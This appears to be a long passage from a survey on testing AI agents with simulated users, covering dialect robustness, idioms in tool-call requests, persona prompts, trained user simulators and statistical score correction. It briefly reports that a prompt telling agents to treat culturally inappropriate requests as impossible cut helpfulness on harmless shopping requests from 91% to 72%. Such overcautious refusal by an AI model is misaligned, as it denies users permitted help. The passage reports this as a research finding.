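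One training method rewarded the model for each dialect feature that an automatic detector found in its answer, and it produced the most features by the detector's count. But in a direct comparison of three training methods, a judge model rated this method's answers the least dialectal in all three varieties, and the human judges also preferred other methods. Counting features, as Multi-VALUE's density also does, evidently doesn't measure whether a text sounds like a speaker of the dialect.

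### Rule-made dialect against natural dialect

The email experiment and Pan and colleagues' tests both rely on Multi-VALUE, so their usefulness depends on whether results with its text predict results with real speakers. The two studies that checked this most directly reached opposite conclusions.

Ziems and colleagues used their program to convert reading-comprehension questions to Indian English, then had Indian speakers correct the converted questions. BERT, an early language model, scored 77.2 in standard English, 70.8 on the program's version and 72.3 on the corrected one. Testing on the program's version therefore overstated the loss by about a third (6.4 points against 4.9), and the result for a second model was similar. They conclude that a model's score on text converted by rules is a lower bound on its score with speakers of the dialect.

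Lin and colleagues found the reverse for AAVE. They used rules to add AAVE features to the same standard questions that AAVE speakers had rewritten, increasing the density of those features step by step. Even the densest version lowered accuracy notably less than the human rewrites did. This suggests that rule-based tests overestimate how well a model would perform with real AAVE speakers.

The difference probably comes from how people produced the natural text. The Indian speakers saw each standard sentence next to the program's version and rephrased or removed the changes that sounded wrong. This removed mistakes that might confuse a model, and it gave the speakers little opportunity to add local vocabulary or turns of phrase. The AAVE speakers wrote whole questions in their own words. One of the words that best distinguished their versions from the originals was "up", as in "wrap it up",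 which no grammar rule would insert. GPT-4o tended to do worse on questions that contained more of these words (a correlation of −0.32). But the correlation for features made by rules was nearly as strong, at −0.26, so vocabulary can't explain everything. The two studies also differed in dialect, models and tasks.

Both sets of human text started from standard English, which may have influenced what people wrote. A guessing game avoids this because the players choose all their own words, and each game still has a known correct answer. *MD3* (2023) presents several thousand recorded conversations between English speakers in India, Nigeria and the United States, including games in which one player describes a word without saying it.

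Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, hid the target word in Indian and American English conversations and asked models to guess it or pick it from a list. Models consistently did worse on the Indian conversations. Their data set, M-MD3, also contains artificial versions of the conversations, with dialect features added to the American ones and removed from the Indian ones.

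Even this comparison isn't a clean test of the rules. The American conversations and their converted versions have the same content, so any drop in performance between them comes from the conversion. The natural Indian conversations come from different players, who gave different clues, perhaps with references the models didn't know. If models do worse on natural Indian English than on the converted text, the cause could be vocabulary, style or the clues themselves.

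The agent's 14.7-point loss with Indian English could therefore be too high or too low an estimate of the loss with real Indian users. Applying the rules at full density exaggerates the grammar, and the rules leave out everything else that makes these users' requests different. To find out which matters more, Indian users would have to word the same ToolTalk requests themselves, without first seeing them in standard English.

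## Idioms and cultural references in instructions

Rules that convert grammar can't supply the regional words and shared references that people use in their requests. An agent needs to understand these when they contain a detail that a tool call requires. If a customer returning a toaster says it is "on the blink", the agent can process the return without understanding the idiom. But if a customer asks for an appointment at "half nine", the agent has to know that this means 9:30 in British English to book the right time.

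### Five requests as tool calls

The table shows requests that an agent might receive in December 2026. The first, third and fourth come from British users, and the second is in Indian English.

| Request | Right argument | Likely wrong argument | What a database check would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me in at half nine" | 09:30 | 08:30 | An appointment an hour too early |
| "Prepone the 2 pm meeting by an hour" | 13:00 | 15:00 | A meeting two hours too late |
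| "Table the proposal" | status "for discussion" | status "postponed" | A proposal missing from the agenda |
| "Deliver it on 5/6" | 2027-06-05 | 2027-05-06 | A delivery 30 days too early |
| "Move it to the Friday after Eid" | 2027-03-12 | 2027-03-26 | A booking two weeks too late |

In Britain "half nine" means 9:30, but its literal German equivalent, "halb neun", means 8:30. "Prepone" is the opposite of "postpone". To "table" a proposal means to put it forward for discussion in Britain but to set it aside in the United States. The next Eid is Eid al-Fitr, around 9 March 2027, so an agent that reuses the 2026 date, 20 March, gets the wrong date.

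Every wrong argument in the table is a valid value, so the tool accepts it and returns no error. Each of these runs would score 0 under τ-bench's rule. An error analysis would class them as the right action with wrong details. In *Lost in Simulation*, this kind of error differed most between SAE and AAVE speakers, although that study didn't look for idioms.

An agent can sometimes complete a task without understanding an unfamiliar expression because the rest of the request gives it enough information. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) illustrates "prepone" with a manager who is leaving early and a meeting that moves to 10 AM. An agent that has never seen the word can still enter 10:00. It needs to know the word only when the user doesn't state the new time, as in the table. Evaluators testing idioms therefore have to check that the agent can't complete the task without understanding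 them, just as evaluators testing paraphrases for robots have to check that the robot needs the instruction.

The database check also depends on which meaning the benchmark's writer intended. If an American had written "table the proposal" or "5/6", the right and wrong columns would swap. Numeric dates often cause this problem. On 132 days of the year (36%), the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, so the date has two readings. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts every valid reading of such dates as correct. This is fair to a model that answers a question, but an agent has to enter a single date in the database, and it must be the one the user meant.

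"The Friday after Eid" is ambiguous because there are two Eids each year, and the date of each depends on sightings of the new moon and can differ by a day between countries. If Eid falls on a Thursday in one country and a Friday in another, the phrase refers to Fridays a week apart. Ordinary words for time also vary by region. *Temporal Expressions in Japanese-to-English Machine Translation* reports that the Japanese "yanoasatte" means four days from now in the standard dialect and three in some areas. A delivery could therefore arrive a day late even though both speakers used the word correctly.

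The effect of idioms and cultural references on a benchmark score depends on whether models understand them, whether models use them unprompted when writing instructions, and whether the benchmark contains them. Most of the research is about understanding, but a model can interpret "prepone" correctly and still never write it when simulating a customer from Mumbai.

### What models understand

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,278 idioms that native speakers collected in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Each idiom appears in sentences and short dialogues, and most also appear in contexts where the words are meant literally. The model picks the meaning from four options. The table groups the languages by how much digital text and support they have, and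 shows accuracy for each group.

| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (such as Japanese) | 97.0% | 35.2% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource (such as Indonesian) | 97.2% | 76.8% | 99.2% | 72.1% |
| Low-resource (such as Yoruba) | 86.7% | 58.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% |

Both models recognise the figurative meaning of nearly every idiom in well-resourced languages, but GPT-5.2 misses about one in eight in the low-resource group. Its accuracy in that group, across figurative and literal uses, rises from 68.5% with single sentences to 77.1% with conversations.

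The low literal scores may be partly due to the question, which asks what the phrase means and so invites the idiom's dictionary definition even when the context is literal. Mixtral, an older and generally weaker model, got 67% of the literal cases right in the high-resource languages, so the stronger models' knowledge of idioms may be lowering their scores. Such errors would be a serious problem for a household robot told to break the ice in the freezer, but an agent that has to act on a sentence might read it differently from a model that has to define a phrase.

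Multiple choice also makes the figurative cases easier, because it lists the correct meaning, which an agent reading a customer's message would have to work out itself. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (2026) notes that its randomly chosen wrong answers may let models succeed by elimination.

To carry out a request that depends on Eid, an agent must know what Eid is and work out its date. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six models on converting dates and festivals between the Gregorian calendar and five others. The models answered 34.5% of the questions correctly on average. A booking agent has to convert in both directions, and the models did worse converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. They also did worse on future dates. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. With a calendar-conversion tool,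 GPT-4o reached 95.3%. A failure on "the Friday after Eid" may therefore reflect the tools a developer provided more than the model's grasp of culture.

#### Knowledge that agents don't use

Models can also know a custom and ignore it while they carry out a task. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* with requests set in 17 countries. In one, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. A clock is an unlucky gift there because it calls to mind a phrase about sending someone off to their end. GPT-4o wrote the 1,225 requests, about half of which break a local norm, and native speakers checked the norms.

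A second model then judged whether the response to each norm-breaking request recognised the problem. As an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o recognised it in 18.1% of shopping requests and 57.1% of questions about discussion forums. As a web agent, it recognised it in 7.9% and 7.6%, respectively. The rates for the five standard models as agents ranged from 1.2% to 12.2%.

Part of this gap probably comes from the measurement. The judge saw the agent's response to a starting web page, where a natural first step is to type a search, while a chatbot answers in prose, which leaves plenty of room for a warning. Prompting also made a large difference. When Qiu and colleagues told the agent to treat culturally inappropriate requests as impossible and showed it two examples, GPT-4o's recognition rose to 25.7% for shopping and 50.9% for forums. The same prompt made some models less helpful. GPT-4's helpfulness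 on shopping requests that broke no norm fell from 91% to 72%.

A database check would count buying the clock as a success, since the user asked for a clock and got one. Whether the agent should warn the user is debatable, because some users know the custom and have reasons to buy the clock anyway. But a benchmark that scores only the final state can't distinguish an agent that warned the user from one that didn't.

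### What models write unprompted

No known study directly counts idioms in model-written and human text. The nearest evidence comes from *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), which looked for frequent words and expressions that appeared only in *New York Times* articles or only in models' versions of them. The journalists used more informal language, despite having a style guide, and more direct expressions such as "at your own risk". According to the paper, it would be trivial to make a model produce any of these, so the difference is in what models tend to write.

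Models have set phrases of their own. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words of model-written English and never in the human corpus used for comparison. An agent could not misread a request because of phrases like this. Counting all fixed expressions could therefore make model-written requests look as idiomatic as human ones, even if they contained none that an agent could misread, such as "half nine".

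Language models asked for slang may not produce the slang people use. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 58,197 examples from GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a dictionary of slang submitted by people. The dictionary was fairly balanced between new words and new uses of old ones, while both models strongly favoured new words. The models' topics were also more cheerful, with definitions about energy, laughter and surprise, while the dictionary's were about sex, money and insults. Some preference for new words is to be expected because the prompts asked for novel slang, but the results still suggest that a simulated customer whose persona prompt asks for slang might use words that no community uses.

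Dilsiz and colleagues found a related weakness in seven small models (8 billion parameters or fewer). They removed a slang expression from each example sentence and asked the models to restore it. Given four options, the models chose correctly 49% of the time. With no options, they supplied the exact expression 2% of the time, and an instruction to use Australian or Indian slang raised this only to 4%. Exact matching is a harsh standard because several expressions can fit a blank. But the models often chose a generic expression instead of the regional one, and a simulated customer would probably do the same.

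Larger models can have the same problem in less common language varieties. Almheiri and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the dialogues for their test, each containing a given idiom. Native speakers had to rewrite nearly all of the text for Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau and Yoruba. Yet the later GPT-5.2 correctly interpreted 97% of figurative uses in the medium-resource group, which includes Emirati Arabic.

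#### AI suggestions and Indian writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) shows how a language model's suggestions can affect the cultural detail in people's writing. The experiment involved 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

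The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity, calculated from numerical representations of meaning, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, close to the 55% it would get by always guessing "Indian".

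To find out which group's writing had shifted toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in one country to texts written without them in the other. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. Both effects are small. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat every pair of texts as independent evidence even though the same texts appear in many pairs.

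An Indian participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and setting off firecrackers at Diwali. Another, writing with GPT-4o's suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A participant writing without help described a Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one who had the model's help described a biryani with "rich flavors and spices". The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals.

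The usual vocabulary counts would not have shown this loss. With suggestions, the share of distinct words in the Indian texts rose to match the Americans', so a developer who tracked only that figure would have concluded that the writing had become richer.

The texts were short essays and emails, not requests to agents, and the model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Participants could also reject suggestions, and they wrote about half of the text themselves. Nobody corrects a simulated user in this way, so the effect could well be stronger. But GPT-4o did offer Indian suggestions once the preceding text made the context Indian, so a persona prompt that describes an Indian customer should help with the choice of subject. The Diwali example suggests that the details may still be generic.

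Real users increasingly write with autocomplete suggestions. If these suggestions make their requests more uniform, generated instructions will become more realistic even if the simulators don't improve. This applies to typed requests on services that offer suggestions, and much less to someone speaking to a robot.

### What agent benchmarks contain

No study appears to have counted idioms or cultural references in the instruction sets used to test agents either. The closest is Wanna and colleagues' informal observation that a set of robot commands included "brinjal" and "kadai". Developers have adapted benchmarks to other countries, and their methods give some idea of what the adapted versions contain.

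In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) made a Japanese version of τ-bench and its later extensions. They translated the text with a language model, then replaced American names, addresses and phone numbers with Japanese ones and converted dollars to yen. Experts reviewed the policies and many of the user instructions. The researchers also repaired faulty tasks and scoring. None of these steps was meant to add idioms or regional expressions.

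Tasks can break without this adaptation. Yano and colleagues compared their version with one that relied on machine translation. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, a judge model classified 54 of 342 retail runs in the machine-translated version as failures caused by the evaluation itself, compared with 4 in theirs. Most of these failures occurred because the tools had Japanese descriptions but still expected English arguments. In others, the agent couldn't find the customer because the name was in English in the database and in Japanese script in the conversation. *BabelArena* (2026) likewise warns that inconsistent names can cause a benchmark to mark correct behavior as wrong.

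This work runs the tasks in another language, but the customer's wishes remain those of the American original. *SEATauBench* (2026), which moves τ-bench into Southeast Asian languages in stages, keeps the tasks and expected final states equivalent so that scores are comparable. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) adapts the cities and teams in requests for football tickets. *WorldBench* (2026) goes further and builds its tasks within each setting instead of translating them, with personas that determine the appropriate organisations, dates, currencies and level of formality. That leaves more room for cultural references, though the instructions may still lack idioms such as "half nine" for a time. The more freely tasks differ between countries, the harder it is to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the language or the task.

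Qiu and colleagues' benchmark contains hundreds of cultural references, but mostly as the subject of the request. The user asking for a clock names the country and writes in plain standard English. The benchmark tests knowledge of customs, so it would reveal little about whether an agent can understand how people in those countries phrase a request.

### A study that would fill the gap

To compare fairly how often people and models use idioms and cultural references, researchers would need to have both write requests for the same tasks. They could show participants from several regions a calendar or an order before and after a change and ask them to request the change in their own words. Showing them as little text as possible would keep them from borrowing its vocabulary, as they might from τ-bench's task descriptions. Several models would write requests for the same changes, with and without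 a persona prompt.

Annotators from each region, who don't know which requests came from people, would then mark idioms, regional words and cultural references. For each one, they would also decide whether misreading it would change a tool call, as it might for "half nine" but probably not for "on the blink". Benchmark developers need to know how often requests contain expressions that would change a tool call if misread. Distinguishing a rate of 2% in human requests from 0.5% in generated ones, at the usual significance level and power, takes about 860 requests from each source, and more if each person writes several.

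Finally, the researchers would run agents on each marked request and on a copy that replaces the expression with a plain equivalent, such as "9:30 am" for "half nine". The difference in success rates would show how much the expressions lower the agents' performance.

### When a benchmark may leave them out

Developers can reasonably exclude idioms and cultural references from instructions. A benchmark task needs one correct final state, but "5/6" could mean May 6 or June 5. If an agent fails a task that combines an unusual idiom with a complicated refund policy, the score doesn't show which one caused the failure. It is cleaner to test tool use with plain requests and to test idioms separately.

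This argument holds if the developer claims only that the agent can complete a task when the request is clear. If the developer wants to predict success with real users or choose between agents, whether the argument holds depends largely on how common the expressions are, as with dialect. Suppose an agent misreads a quarter of the expressions that affect a tool call and would otherwise have completed those tasks. If 2% of requests contain one, its success rate falls by half a percentage point, which most developers could ignore. For a group of users who include one in 20% of their requests, it falls by five points, and a benchmark without these expressions would not show the drop.

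Real agents usually know something about the customer, which also weakens the objection about ambiguity. If the customer's record has a British address and the shop's policy says to follow local date formats, "5/6" can only mean 5 June, and an ordinary database check can score the result. Without such information, the agent should ask which date the customer means, so the benchmark needs a simulated user who can answer.

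## Tests of more realistic simulated users, and corrections from small human samples

Developers have tried to make simulated users more realistic by rewriting their prompts, training models on real users' messages, and extracting descriptions of users from real conversations. These changes often make the messages look more human, but few have reliably brought the agent's success rate closer to the rate it achieves with real people. Developers can also leave the simulator unchanged and correct its results with a small number of human conversations.

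### Persona prompts

The easiest fix is to tell the simulated user how people behave. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou and colleagues based a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini on the differences they had found between people and simulators. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 τ-bench tasks.

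| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
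| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

With the persona prompt, politeness and the share of words in the first two messages moved about halfway to the human level. But the persona prompt was further from people on uncertainty and emotion, which the standard prompt had nearly matched.

The User-Sim Index, the study's composite score for resemblance to people, fell partly because of its formula. The index compares rates proportionally, so the drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers the score almost as much as the 11-point rise in calibration error. The rise in calibration error matters more, but it is uncertain because the fifty tasks are spread over five levels of difficulty. That averages ten tasks per level, and a success rate from ten single runs can have a standard error of 16 points. Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting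 can't work.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues changed only one behavior, telling the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers and 1.0 for Nigerians. The new prompt also lowered the simulated success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, so some of the improvement may only reflect that the simulated rate moved closer to the rates of groups that succeed less often. Some of these changes are probably also noise from rerunning the 18 tasks.

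The researchers also gave the simulated customer a name and a city, as in "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. The agent succeeded with 55.6% of the simulated Indian customers, compared with 46.2% of the real Indian participants. They saw no obvious dialect features or cultural references in the messages, so this prompt did not produce the language needed to test the agent with these groups.

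#### Moods and exaggerated acting

τ-bench's own task descriptions contain simple personas, such as Mei Davis's sadness and brevity. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, compared six simulators with and without them. When the description said that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages were more than twice as long with the descriptions as without them. The same persona can therefore produce a different test depending on the model that plays it.

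Removing the persona descriptions raised the average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% and made almost no difference on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues think the descriptions had made the retail tasks artificially difficult. Exaggerated acting can't fully explain the gain, because the largest increase, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o, whose tone the descriptions hardly affected. The language model that separated the personas from the tasks may also have made some tasks clearer.

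One possible remedy is to specify the customer's behavior rather than their personality. For *Back in Style* (2026), a sociolinguist wrote eight customer personas as sets of stylistic features, each with instructions for the model. The study compares these with the usual personas, which use adjectives and example phrases. It evaluates only the simulated customer's messages, so it can't show whether tests with these personas better predict an agent's success.

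### Simulated users that change with the agent

A persona prompt leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest as the conversation goes on. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (ICML 2026), Lin, Yun and colleagues argue that this can distort comparisons between agents.

Suppose a developer tests two health coaches on a language model simulating a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model plays the man as a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model plays him as less active. If the second coach gets the higher rating, the reason may be that its simulated user was easier to coach.

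Let $L$ be the attributes in the prompt, $X$ the person's full set of attributes, $a$ the agent and $Y$ the outcome. The average outcome with simulated users is

$$E[Y \mid a, L] = \sum_X E[Y \mid a, X, L]\; P(X \mid a, L) .$$

In a randomized experiment with people, the last term would be $P(X \mid L)$, because people have their attributes before they meet the agent. With simulated users, this term can depend on $a$, so the two agents may be tested on different populations of users even though every prompt was the same.

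To test for this, Lin and colleagues had agents recommend a book or a film while praising or criticising it. They then asked the simulated users about characteristics that the conversation could not have changed in a real person, such as race, citizenship and political party. The answers often differed between the two conditions, although two of the smaller models showed very little difference in the film test. Chance alone would produce some difference with 30 conversations per persona and condition. The conditions also differed more than two customer-service agents usually do, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary test.

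Adding details to the persona can reduce the drift, depending on which details are added. In a related survey experiment, fixing the simulated person's region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, but fixing answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. In the book and film tests, extra details helped many but not all models. For a simulated shop customer, a useful detail might be how well she knows the returns policy.

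### Models trained to write as users

General-purpose assistants are trained to be clear and helpful, which may make them worse at imitating users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that better assistants make worse simulated users, and introduces UserLM, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation. GPT-4o's performance on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user. In one example, the assistant solved a problem when GPT-4o played the user and made simple, direct requests, but failed when UserLM stated the same problem correctly in different words.

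A lower score is more realistic only if the agent scores similarly with people. On τ-bench, where this has been compared, the agent did worse with UserLM and three other specialised models than with people, apparently because these models had trouble following the task descriptions. Their calibration errors ranged from 10.9 to 22.0 points, while GPT-4o's was 9.6 with an ordinary prompt. In Kantharuban and Mueller's test, the agent's success rate differed by 39 points between UserLM and people.

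In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did, and it used words of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It learned from the chats of people who were not working from a written description with postcodes and fallback preferences, so it probably got little practice at following one. Training on the 451 participants' conversations might help, but Zhou and colleagues kept these for testing, since a simulator trained on them would already have seen the answers.

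Other training methods give the developer more control over what the simulated user does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, trained a model that receives one of six instructions before each message, such as to supply information, correct the assistant or accept its answer. The model followed the instruction in 86.6% of its messages, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o and 44.9% for UserLM. A single language model labeled the training data, supplied part of the training reward and scored the results, which may have inflated the trained model's score. A developer could use this control to make a simulated customer object when an agent misstates a policy, but would still need data from people to decide how often customers should object.

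A trained simulator also has to react sensibly to agents that were not in its training data. *ConvApparel*, a study of shopping conversations, tested this by training a simulator only on conversations with a good system and then pairing it with a worse one. The simulator changed its behavior much as real shoppers did. This is encouraging for training on data from the right setting, but the study measured how humanlike the simulator's behavior was, not how often an agent completed tasks.

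### Simulators built from real conversations

RealUserSim keeps the general-purpose model and gives it a profile of a real person. Zhu and colleagues made 7,275 of these profiles from 21,637 English conversations in WildChat. For each user, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands, with examples from the user's own messages. One command is to say "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, and one of its examples is "hmm i think the older people".

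In a test of the profiles on 600 conversations, GPT-4o played each user with and without the profile, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five characteristics.

| Characteristic | Matches without profile | Matches with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
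| Pace and order of requests | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |

The overall match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%, but a high match rate on technical knowledge raises both figures. On the other four characteristics, the average rose from 7% to 33%. Language style remained the hardest to reproduce.

These results are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Two conversations by the same person might match on style only half the time, in which case 26% would be quite good. The test also gave the simulator some help, because for 150 of the 600 conversations, the profile was based only on the conversation under test. Zhu and colleagues removed the quoted examples in these cases but kept the commands derived from them.

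On τ-bench, adding random profiles lowered the average success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, which Zhu and colleagues describe as realistic friction. But these averages cover only six simulators and have standard errors of about 2.5 and 3.1 points. The changes for individual simulators ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. Both extremes came from gpt-oss-20b, which Zhu and colleagues say ignored the persona instructions. If it did, changes that large can occur even when the profile has no effect.

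Some of the reported failures also look like the simulator's fault. A simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed" without saying which ones, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. Another was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but agreed to cancel at the first attempt. In a third case the agent was more clearly to blame, because it took "GIMME A REFUND PLS" as a request to cancel.

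#### Checking the profiles against human outcomes

Kantharuban and Mueller compared RealUserSim with their method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE). CUE turns a conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behavior and style, then turns the numbers into written commands. A second model can generate new lists, so developers can simulate new users as well as existing ones. Training compares what a person wrote with what several language models would have written at the same point, so that the commands suppress the models' habits. CUE also adds eight example messages from similar conversations.

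The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each method and people on τ-bench's tasks when the method generated new users. Lower is better.

| Model playing the customer | Measure | Standard prompt | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Success rate | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| | Share of failures due to the customer | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Success rate | 9 | 5 | 10 |
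| | Share of failures due to the customer | 8 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Success rate | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| | Share of failures due to the customer | 12 | 63 | 6 |

CUE clearly improved on the standard prompt with Gemini, made little difference with GPT-5.4 mini, and made the success rate less accurate with Llama. RealUserSim came closest to the human success rate with GPT-5.4 mini, but its simulated customers caused far too many of the failures, so its accuracy is partly due to errors that cancel out. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods, because CUE learned partly from customer-service conversations and RealUserSim only from chatbot users.

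CUE can also replay a particular participant, which would let a developer reuse an expensive human study on a newer agent. In a replay test on document writing, a judge model scored the results from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.4 mini, scores with CUE differed from those with the matching person by 2.2 points on average, compared with 5.8 for RealUserSim. Scores for two people with the same task differed by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

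Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, improved the descriptions with a system that writes one, simulates the conversation, compares the simulation with the original conversation and revises the description. The average similarity score, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 3.4 to 4.9 after one revision and 6.1 after ten. They then trained a small model to write the improved descriptions directly, and these worked better than GPT-5.5's. But the score measures only resemblance, so we can't tell from it whether an agent's success rate with simulated users moved closer to its rate with people.

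### Sampling a wider range of requests

A simulator that sounds human may still represent only part of the population. Kantharuban and Mueller compared the style of simulated and human conversations from PRISM, a study with participants from diverse backgrounds. By a strict measure of similarity, 81% of the conversations simulated by CUE resembled at least one human conversation, compared with 67% for the next best method. But only 69% of the human conversations resembled one of CUE's, while 78% resembled one of UserLM's.

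Verbalized sampling is a prompting method for getting more variety from the same model. The developer asks the model for several different requests at once, with an estimate of how likely each one is, and then picks one at random, weighted by those estimates. In the earlier example, a model started 40% of its rewordings with "Could you" because it wrote each one without the others in its context. When a model lists five candidates together, its context includes the ones it has already written. The developer is also asking for a range of possible requests, so less typical wordings are good answers too.

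The method could help with expressions that a model can interpret but rarely writes, such as "prepone". It can't supply expressions that the model hasn't learned, and the probabilities are only the model's estimates of how users write. If the model estimates that 1% of customers would write "prepone" and the true figure in Mumbai is 20%, the test will still contain too few uses of the word. In a conversation, the developer also has to keep each simulated customer's style consistent, since a customer who is terse in one message and chatty in the next is unrealistic.

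Greenstein and colleagues also ask for several candidates at a time in their method for function-calling requests. None of the simulators compared with people on τ-bench used verbalized sampling, so its effect on the accuracy of an agent's score there is unknown.

### Correcting the score with human conversations

A developer can still use an imperfect simulator by measuring its error on a small human sample and correcting for it. Suppose people and simulated customers both attempt the same 200 randomly chosen tasks, and simulated customers also attempt many more from the same source. On the shared tasks, the agent succeeds with 70% of the people and 74% of the simulated customers. On the rest, it succeeds with 76% of the simulated customers. The simulator overstates the success rate by 4 points on the shared tasks, so a simple corrected estimate is $76 - 4 = 72$ percent.

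Prediction-powered inference is a general version of this correction. Its estimate of the success rate with people is

$$\hat S = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n) ,$$

where $\bar Y_n$ is the success rate with people on the $n$ shared tasks, $\bar F_n$ is the simulated rate on those tasks, and $\bar F_N$ is the simulated rate on $N$ other tasks. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives the 72% above. With $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the simulator and gives 70%.

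Because the shared tasks are a random sample, $\bar F_N - \bar F_n$ is zero on average. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, however unrealistic the simulator. The weight affects only the precision. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight and the resulting variance are

$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_F}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat S) \approx \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2) ,$$

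where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated outcomes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them on the same task. The variance falls by the square of the correlation.

| Correlation | Best weight | Estimate | Reduction in variance | Human conversations needed for the same precision without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 70.4% | 4% | 208 |
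| 0.8 | 0.86 | 71.7% | 64% | 556 |

At a correlation of 0.2, thousands of simulated conversations are worth about eight human ones. The simple correction with $\lambda = 1$ would be worse than ignoring the simulator, because it would raise the variance by about 50%. The developer therefore has to estimate $\lambda$ from the shared tasks, which adds a small error when there are few of them.

#### How large the correlation is likely to be

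The correlation is probably low on τ-bench. When the human and simulated success rates are equal, Kantharuban and Mueller's score for agreement on outcomes is about $(1+\rho)/2$. After a rough adjustment for unequal rates, the standard simulators' scores of 0.50 to 0.56 correspond to correlations between about 0.05 and 0.2. CUE's best score, 0.62, corresponds to about 0.26, which would reduce the variance by 7%.

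Even a perfect simulator would fall well short of a correlation of 0.8 on many benchmarks, because the outcome of a single conversation depends partly on chance. Suppose the tasks' long-run success rates range evenly from 0% to 100%, and the simulator matches the rate on every task exactly. The correlation between one simulated and one human conversation would be only 0.33. Averaging five simulated runs per task would raise it to 0.49, and no number of runs could raise it above 0.58, so the variance would fall by a third at most. A correlation of 0.8 requires an agent that nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails the others.

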